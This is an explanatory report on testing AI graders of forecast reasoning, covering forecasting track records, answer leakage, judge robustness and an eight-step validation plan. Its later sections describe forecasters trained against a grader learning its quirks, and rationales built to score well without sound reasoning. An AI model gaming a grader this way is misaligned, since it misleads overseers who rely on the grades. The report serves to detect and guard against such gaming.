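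A single disaster could have reversed the ranking of the two groups. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, and over the 10- and 25-year questions the experts scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. For the full century the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate does not help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

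Above all, the study scored numbers that people gave at a rate of about one country a minute. It provides evidence about expertise but includes no explanations for a process grader to assess.

### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

When long-range outcomes aren't yet known, one could ask what the best short-range forecasters believe about the long run. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity by 2100. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either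 group's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about any of the long-run risks.

Short-run skill cannot settle this particular argument, because accurate forecasters are on both sides of it. Such skill may still be useful over the long run, since the questions about 2100 have no answers yet. Even a strong correlation would have settled the argument only for someone who already assumed that skill carries over. The test was also weak, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and with 38 questions a good part of the difference between individuals is luck. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

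People already rely on the assumption that results on short questions carry over to long ones. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) justifies this by noting that the best models approach superforecasters in accuracy. But that accuracy was measured on ordinary benchmark questions, and the dashboard's forecasts may be wrong in ways those questions cannot reveal.

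### When the trend breaks

The tournament's resolved questions show how good forecasters fare when a field speeds up. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four errors are hardly independent, since they all come from underestimating the same trend. The superforecasters' caution helped them on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and their median forecast of $4.50 was closer than the experts' $3.50.

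Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of newer AI forecasts and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

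Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so Todd often forecast halfway between the two. Todd also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it was a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasting courses teach people to predict something between a recent spurt and the long-run average, and this usually works. The markers count against anyone who reasons only from the current situation, so they might well have penalised a forecaster who relied entirely on the new trend. If so, a grader whose weights come from 2011–15 would have given the worse forecast a higher score.

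A forecaster can choose among several base rates, so a broken trend doesn't show that base rates in general fail. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and people had solved one of them in 26 years, or about 4% a year. That September, OpenAI published a solution to another, found by AI. The history of the problems was one comparison class. The recent growth in AI's mathematical ability was another, and it suggested a higher chance. A rubric that gives a mark for using a base rate would give it for either one.

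Following the steepest trend has also led to errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to score, so the sample is not random.

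All of this happened within two years, so a field can change in kind even over a short horizon, and a longer one leaves more time for that to happen. If the chance of such a change is 5% each year, the chance of at least one by 2040 is about 51%. Forecasters can recover by revising their forecasts. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, but the corrections would not have helped anyone still using the early-2025 forecasts.

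A longer horizon can also change which subjects a forecast depends on. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people earned good reputations by extending graphs of AI capability, but that the future of AI now depends more on politics, economics and culture, which they have a worse record of forecasting. The cold forecast similarly depends on both virology, which determines whether a nasal spray works, and habits, which determine whether people use it every winter.

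Long-range advice is often conditional too. A philanthropist wants to know how likely colds are to halve *if* the project gets its money. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The models have improved since, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

### A long wait and a long chain

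Researchers also use "long-horizon" for tasks that take an AI agent many steps. These tasks are hard because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 37% chance. A forecast about an outcome years away may take only three steps of reasoning, but it is hard because the world can change in the meantime.

| | Few steps | Many dependent steps |
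|---|---|---|
| **Answer soon** | Will a share close above $300 tomorrow? | Will this agent fix the software bug? |
| **Answer in years** | Will a country test a nuclear weapon by 2050? | Will this research programme end colds? |

Results from the top right-hand corner are encouraging. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried to predict from unfinished work whether a coding agent would succeed. An AI judge compares several partial attempts at the same task, writes a weighted list of criteria for that task and stage, and scores each attempt. Good signs include reproducing the bug and testing an edit, and bad ones include browsing the same files again and again. The table shows how often the chosen attempt solved the problem, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

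| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Early scores, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Early scores, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice among eight | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The 20-step row is the fairer test of prediction because, by step 60, at least one attempt had already finished on 312 of Nemotron's tasks and 483 of Qwen's. In a separate training experiment, the scores ranked the better of two attempts first in only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

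Early signs predict the result here partly because the agents seldom give up a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug. The judge also draws on lessons from earlier tasks with known results, more than half of them from the same software project. A judge of 14-year forecasts would have no comparable set of finished forecasts to learn from.

The scores have another limit that matters for anyone hoping to use such grades on long questions. They need only put attempts at the same task and stage in the right order, so Yao and colleagues allow them to differ from the true chance of success by an offset:

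score = chance of success + offset

The offset is the same for every attempt in a group but can change from one task or stage to the next. Suppose it is +0.3 at step 20 and −0.1 at step 60:

| Attempt | Stage | True chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 20 | 30% | 0.60 |
| B | Step 20 | 50% | 0.80 |
| C | Step 60 | 55% | 0.45 |
| D | Step 60 | 75% | 0.65 |

The scores put each pair in the right order, but B scores higher than both C and D even though its chances are worse. A grader like this could help choose among eight runs of an AI forecaster on the cold question. It could not show whether the best run deserves as much trust as a forecast about next month's inflation, because the two scores have different offsets.

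Research has both difficulties at once, since a project can take hundreds of steps and its value may stay unclear for years. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested the earliest judgment in a project, deciding what to try. Six AI models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed small experiments, 415 in all. The models set a threshold for each result, forecast whether the result would pass it, and ranked their proposals. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones.

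The proposing agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate. But six outside judges, who saw only the paper and the written proposals, scored 0.179 when Kanke averaged their probabilities. Averaging explains some of the judges' better score. Against a single fresh copy of the same model, which is a fairer comparison, the agent's advantage was 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.021. The agents had searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but a grader that rewarded this research would have rewarded work that did not measurably improve their forecasts. However, each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the judges may have received most of what the agents had found.

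The agent's rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, its first choice was the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well as using its ranking.

Each experiment had at most 45 minutes to run, so the results came quickly. Passing a threshold is also a much smaller achievement than opening a fruitful line of research. Earlier work that Kanke cites suggests that assessments can change a lot as research proceeds. Expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

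## How can a process grader be tested before anyone relies on it?

A government office might use an AI system to forecast policy five years ahead, such as whether Britain will require a licence to train the largest AI models by the end of 2031. A second AI model would grade the system's reasoning from 0 to 10, and the office would want to know how far to trust the grades. Nobody can score the five-year forecasts yet, but researchers can test the grader on questions that resolve sooner, look for ways its grades could mislead, and store the forecasts for scoring later. A full study has eight steps.

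### 1. Fix the rubric and hypotheses in advance

Researchers who test many criteria against the outcomes will find some that seem to work. Among 60 criteria with no connection to accuracy, about three will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Pre-registration, filing a dated plan before the analysis, guards against this.

The best existing model for such a plan is the one for *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. The researchers filed it on 10 March 2025, ten days before they received the full set of AI scores. It specified which explanations would count, how to measure accuracy and which statistical test to use. They also reported where they departed from it, including a change that removed 27 of the 55,463 forecasts. The plan covered only the main comparison with older text measures. The researchers later added the comparisons with track records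 and human ratings, and the test on 2025 questions, so those results deserve a little less confidence.

The office's plan should also define what would count as failure. For example, the office could commit to dropping the grader if the grades add nothing to the grader's own forecast.

The rubric itself can probably be simple. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of getting an AI model to apply a marking scheme. They used four sets of work that experts had already marked: school essays, AI responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's marks were from the experts', as a percentage of the marking scale:

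| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole rubric | 13% | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Rubric rewritten in more detail by an AI model | 13% | 44% | 13% | 13% |
| Each required item checked separately | – | – | 14% | 9% |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 14% | 24% | – | – |
| Prompt tuned automatically on artificial examples | 20% | 47% | 12% | 19% |

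The plain rubric was best or close to best every time. It also did at least as well as non-experts, who were off by 16% on the essays and 19% on the biology answers, though only three people marked each set. The rubric's results fit the finding that GPT-4o's marker scores became erratic when researchers asked about one pattern at a time.

However, as on Prophet Arena, a grader can come fairly close to the experts' marks by giving everything a middling mark. On the DNA orders, four models with automatically tuned prompts had exactly the same error, which suggests that each gave every attempt the same mark. Dev and colleagues also tested agreement with experts, not with later events. Their results can help the office choose a rubric format, but not decide whether to trust the grades.

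### 2. Measure reliability across graders, prompts and models

The office could take 200 forecasts and have three models from different companies grade each one twice with each of three wordings of the rubric, for a total of 18 grades per forecast. Researchers can then calculate how much of the variation in grades comes from the forecasts and how much from the model, the wording or chance.

In *PReMISE* (2026), an AI model rewrites each definition in the grader's rubric without adding or removing any requirement. If the forecasts rank differently when the grader uses the new definitions, the grades depend partly on phrasing.

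The two models that scored the Explanation Quality Markers gave individual pattern scores that correlated at 0.65. If the office's graders agreed equally well, the average of three graders' scores would have a reliability of 0.85, according to the formula for averaging raters. That would be high enough to continue, though the models might agree only because they both score polished writing higher.

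### 3. Keep the outcome away from the forecaster and the grader

Pastcasting provides outcomes without the wait, and AI can now produce the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain how FutureSearch made its question set. They began with 2,500 texts, most of them news articles. An AI agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added precise rules for resolving them, which gave 14,073 questions. Further agents rated each question on quality, clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. The researchers kept only those with top ratings on all three, then removed duplicates. This left 1,499 questions, including 526 about regulation or US public policy.

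AI agents also resolved the questions. Bosse and colleagues' expert checked 100 of them and found two wrong outcomes and two questions that the system should have cancelled. The agents struggled most to confirm that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database, but the agents took the absence of news as a "no". Policy questions often pose this difficulty, so people should check a sample, which took the expert about 13 minutes per question.

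The documents used in the test can leak the answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, set Google to return only pages from before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned an article from 2016, but a "related articles" box on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

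El Lahib and colleagues then took 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. An AI model's Brier score on these was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself.

Search results can hint at later events even when they include only old, unchanged pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. The forecaster and the grader should therefore both work from a frozen collection of documents, as in Bench to the Future 2.

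Answers can also leak through training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, seemed to know too much about questions from late 2025. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which the usual check would treat as evidence of leakage. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the months close to the end of its training data than about later ones.

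A small leak can do a lot of damage. Suppose an honest forecast has a Brier score of b, and leaked information moves it a fraction w of the way to the true answer. The remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, so the score becomes (1 − w)²b and the improvement is

b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happens scores 0.36. A model that partly remembers the event and forecasts 70% scores 0.09, which is three-quarters of the way to the perfect score of 0 that knowing the answer would allow.

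Zhang and Stadie recommend two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data ends, because error should rise gradually if the model isn't recalling answers. The other adds a control model whose training data is too old to contain any of the answers, and tests whether the newer model's advantage is larger on questions it might have memorised. The office could adapt the second check to graders by having an older and a newer model grade the same forecasts. If the newer grader predicts accuracy better only on questions that resolved before its training data ended, it is probably relying on memorised outcomes.

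Researchers can also inspect the text of a forecaster's rationale. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits it into separate claims and works out when each one became known. This catches a forecaster that cites a later event, but not one that adjusts its probability without mentioning the event.

### 4. Compare forecasts on the same question

A grader can seem to predict accuracy just by giving higher grades on easy questions. Suppose one event has a 3% chance of happening and another has a 50% chance. Forecasts that state exactly those probabilities will have expected Brier scores of about 0.03 and 0.25, where lower is better. If evidence is plentiful for the first event and scarce for the second, rationales about the first may look better and get higher grades. Grades will then correlate with accuracy, even if the grader can't tell a good forecast from a bad one on either question.

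The remedy is to measure both relative to the question:

relative grade = grade − average grade on that question

relative accuracy = average Brier score on that question − Brier score

The correlation between these two numbers shows whether the better-graded forecasts on a question tend to be the more accurate ones.

For this to work, the forecasts on each question have to differ. When Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on difficult questions, its answers had an average standard deviation of only eight percentage points. Suppose the runs are scattered around the true probability p in a bell curve with standard deviation s. Even a perfect grader, one that knew p, would then reach a correlation of only

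√(s² / (s² + 2p(1 − p)))

With p at 30% and s at eight points, the ceiling is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.05 between runs of one system would be a respectable result. The ceiling rises to 0.29 if forecasts from different systems spread out by 20 points, so the study should include several systems. The ceiling is also higher if all the runs err in the same direction.

Small correlations need large samples. The number of independent forecasts that gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

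n = (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

| True correlation | Independent forecasts needed | Comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 215 | The markers on single human forecasts |
| 0.10 | 780 | A rough estimate for AI explanations |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | About two-fifths of the 0.12 ceiling |

Forecasts on the same question are not independent, because a single outcome can make every careful forecast on it look good or bad. If there are m forecasts on each question, a total of N forecasts is worth only about

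N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ (rho) measures how much the evidence from two forecasts on the same question overlaps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

The test of the markers on 2025 questions had 42,809 forecasts but only 24 questions. If ρ were as low as 0.05, those forecasts would be worth about 475 independent ones. Adding more forecasters could not raise that number above 480, which is 24 divided by 0.05.

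For the policy grader, ρ is likely to be higher because runs of one system resemble each other. If ρ is 0.3, eight forecasts on each of FutureSearch's 526 policy questions would provide as much information as about 1,360 independent forecasts, enough to detect a correlation of 0.08. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take about 1,200 questions, and no number of extra runs on the original 526 would be enough. Several questions may also depend on the same event, such as a government shutdown, so researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole topics instead of single forecasts.

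### 5. Test what the grade adds

The study should test the grade's incremental validity over five other signals:

| Signal | How it could make a poor grader look good |
|---|---|
| Length | The grader prefers long rationales, and more thorough systems write more |
| The probability and its distance from 50% | The grader prefers bold or cautious numbers, and those happen to do better |
| Model identity | Better models both write and forecast better |
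| Past accuracy | The grader recognises the style of a system with a good record |
| The grader's own forecast | The grader rewards forecasts that agree with its own |

It is easy to overlook that a grader's scores can depend on the forecast probability rather than the reasoning. In FutureSearch's set, 29% of the questions resolved "yes", but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. The lower of two forecasts on the same question would therefore often have been the better one, and a grader that simply favoured lower probabilities would have appeared to recognise good reasoning.

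To test the grader, researchers first predict accuracy from the five signals alone, then add the grade and check whether it improves the predictions for questions they have set aside. If the grade helps only because it identifies the better model, adding it will not improve these predictions.

The grader's own forecast is the most important of the five. A capable AI model that reads a policy question will probably have some view of the answer. It may then give high grades to forecasts close to that view and low grades to the rest, while explaining its grades in the language of the rubric. Such grades reflect the model's own forecast, so they can predict accuracy quite well if the model forecasts well, but they don't measure the soundness of the reasoning.

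To check for this, the office can give the same frozen documents to a fresh session of the grading model and ask for a probability, without showing it the forecast or the rationale. The squared difference between this probability and the system's forecast measures their disagreement. If r₁ is the grade's correlation with accuracy, r₂ is agreement's correlation with accuracy, and r₃ is the correlation between the grade and agreement, then the grade's correlation with accuracy after allowing for agreement is

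(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

With made-up but plausible values of 0.19, 0.25 and 0.6, the result is 0.05. A grader that looked as good as the markers would add very little, and confirming that small contribution would take 3,100 independent forecasts instead of 215.

If nothing remains, the office should ask the grading model for forecasts and average them with the system's own. That would be more honest than presenting a forecast as a process grade, and researchers could check the forecasts with Brier scores. A process grade would be most valuable when a well-informed forecaster disagrees with everyone else, as on Brazil's recycling bill, and a disguised forecast fails in those cases.

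### 6. Plant flaws, then change only the wording

Researchers need experiments to find out what a grader responds to, because correlations can't show it. They can weaken a good argument and see whether its grade falls, then reword another without changing its substance and see whether the grade stays the same.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested AI judges of mathematical reasoning by making four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions. One copy had a wrong number in the middle, another was missing the last quarter of its reasoning, and a third had only its final answer changed. In the fourth, the same wrong answer replaced the right one everywhere, so the reasoning still seemed to support it.

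The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions with a wrong number in the middle. Two of them accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but the drop was smaller when the reasoning agreed with that answer. The third still accepted most solutions with wrong answers. The two stricter judges seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer matched, although one wrong number in a long solution is a small flaw that some readers might forgive.

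A forecast grader could easily have the same weakness. The markers give the most weight to whether the explanation fits the probability, and a bad argument can fit a bad probability. Taşaltı and colleagues also point out that two judges who both follow the final answer will agree for the wrong reason, so step 2 can't detect this problem.

For policy forecasts, useful flaws to plant include:

- a base rate that is too high or too low by a factor of three
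- a law from the wrong country
- one news report presented as two independent sources
- a missing paragraph that contained the best evidence against the conclusion

Each damaged rationale should keep the original's probability, so that the grader has to notice the flaw itself. About 200 pairs of original and damaged rationales are enough to detect an average fall in score of one-fifth of the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. Policy experts should confirm that each flaw weakens the argument.

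Researchers should also check that the edits can't be detected from superficial clues in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used 285 records that each contained an error at a known step. A classifier that looked at each step separately found the faulty one every time, while GPT-4.1 did so in 61% of records. Because such a simple program found every error, the text probably contains clues that have little to do with reasoning. GPT-4.1's success rate was 62% after another AI model reworded the faulty steps, so GPT-4.1, at least, did not seem to depend on the exact wording.

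Other judges are less stable. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free RAND software that generates tests of this kind and uses it on four AI judges. None was reliable on all four tasks. On two of the three tasks where the researchers tried layout changes, the judges did worst when only the spacing or indentation changed. In records of AI agents at work, three judges each correctly marked 14 of 16 copies altered to break the rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly marked 11. When the software reworded ten school essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only four. Ten essays are too few for a precise estimate, since that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. The office should run the same tests on a few hundred forecasts.

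A tougher test is to have an AI model write bad rationales that are meant to score well. *PReMISE* lists tricks such as impressive formatting, irrelevant detail, invented statistics and subtle errors mixed in with true statements. A grader that prefers a rationale using any of these tricks to a plain, sound one isn't ready for use.

### 7. Plot validity against horizon

All the tests so far use questions that resolve quickly, and pastcasting can't extend them to five years. Suppose the forecasting model's training data ends in January 2026 and the test takes place in December 2026. The longest clean question then spans about 11 months. If the office asked the model to pretend it is 2021 and forecast something that resolved last month, the model would already know most of what happened in between. A model old enough not to know about those years would be too weak to stand in for the current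 one.

The office can instead ask about the same policy with several deadlines. For the licensing question, these might be one, three and six months away, and one, two and five years away. Researchers calculate the correlation between grades and accuracy for each deadline as the results come in, and keep the unresolved forecasts and their grades in a sealed record.

Measuring the slope takes more data than measuring a single correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.19 at one horizon to 0.10 at another, the study needs about 1,860 independent forecasts at each horizon.

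Validity may fall at longer horizons because the world is harder to predict further ahead, which would weaken every signal. Researchers can check this by plotting the validity of another signal, such as how close each forecast is to the average of several systems, beside that of the grade. If only the grade's validity falls, the rubric probably rewards habits that suit short-term questions.

Policy forecasting offers an example of such a habit. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved "no", because governments and bodies such as the EU move slowly. A grader tuned on those questions would learn to reward doubt about official plans. But many of the same plans may go through within five years, so that doubt could make five-year forecasts worse.

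A flat line from one month to one year would be encouraging, but extending it to five years would still be a guess.

### 8. Retest after optimising against the grader

When Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, it showed that training can break the link between what a system writes and what it does. The office should therefore test the grader again under the pressure it will face in use.

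Researchers can train one copy of the forecaster to get high grades, leave another unchanged, and give both new questions. They can then compare the two on the original grader's grades, grades from a judge in a different model family, and outcome scores. The second judge is useful because a forecaster trained on grades from one company's model may learn to suit quirks that another company's model doesn't share.

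| Original grader | Judge from another family | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The training helped |
| Higher | No change | No change | The forecaster learned the original grader's quirks |
| Higher | Higher | No change | Both graders reward something unrelated to accuracy |

A result of "no change" is informative only if the test is large enough to detect a change. If the two copies' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on events with an 80% chance of happening, the test needs about 1,100 independent questions to detect a 0.01 improvement in the Brier score with 80% power.

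Researchers should also recalculate the correlation between grades and accuracy using only the trained copy's forecasts. Training could make the forecasts better on average while making the grades useless for telling good forecasts from bad ones, for instance if nearly every rationale now gets a 9. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of training methods, recommend evaluating a model's ability separately from the quality of the feedback it receives. They warn that models and evaluators can adapt to each other while results on independent measures stop improving. If training continues, the office would therefore have to repeat the retest after each round.

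The same applies, less severely, if the office never trains on the grades but runs the forecaster many times and keeps the best-graded answer. The retest should then use the forecasts the grader selects.

### What each level of evidence would justify

| Use of the grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Screening out weak work | Graders agree, the worst-graded forecasts on a question are less accurate than the rest, and planted flaws lower the grade |
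| Ranking forecasts | The grade also separates good forecasts from average ones, and still does so after allowing for the grader's own forecast |
| Training a forecaster | Accuracy on new questions also rises along with the grades, and a judge from another model family sees the improvement too |
| Replacing outcomes | The grade also predicts accuracy at the full five-year horizon, for a forecaster that has trained on it |

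Screening has the lowest requirements because a mistake does little harm, as long as a low grade leads to a second look, not automatic rejection. If grades and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.19, about 42% of the forecasts in the lowest third of grades will be more accurate than the median forecast. The office could reasonably rerun the forecasts in that third or ask an expert to read them, but throwing them away would waste a lot of good work.

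Using the grader for ranking requires separate evidence because the grader, like the markers, may mainly detect weak forecasts. The study should recalculate the correlation without the worst-graded third. Using it for training requires even stronger evidence, and the office should keep scoring the forecaster on short questions during training to check whether grades rise without any gain in accuracy.

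If grades replaced outcomes, the office would treat a high grade as proof that a five-year forecast was good and never check what happened. Forecasts made in December 2026 can't justify that before December 2031, when their outcomes are known. By then the office will probably be using a newer forecaster and grader, and the stored results will describe the old ones. Those results would still show whether the rubric picked out good five-year forecasts, but the office would have to repeat the shorter tests on the new models.
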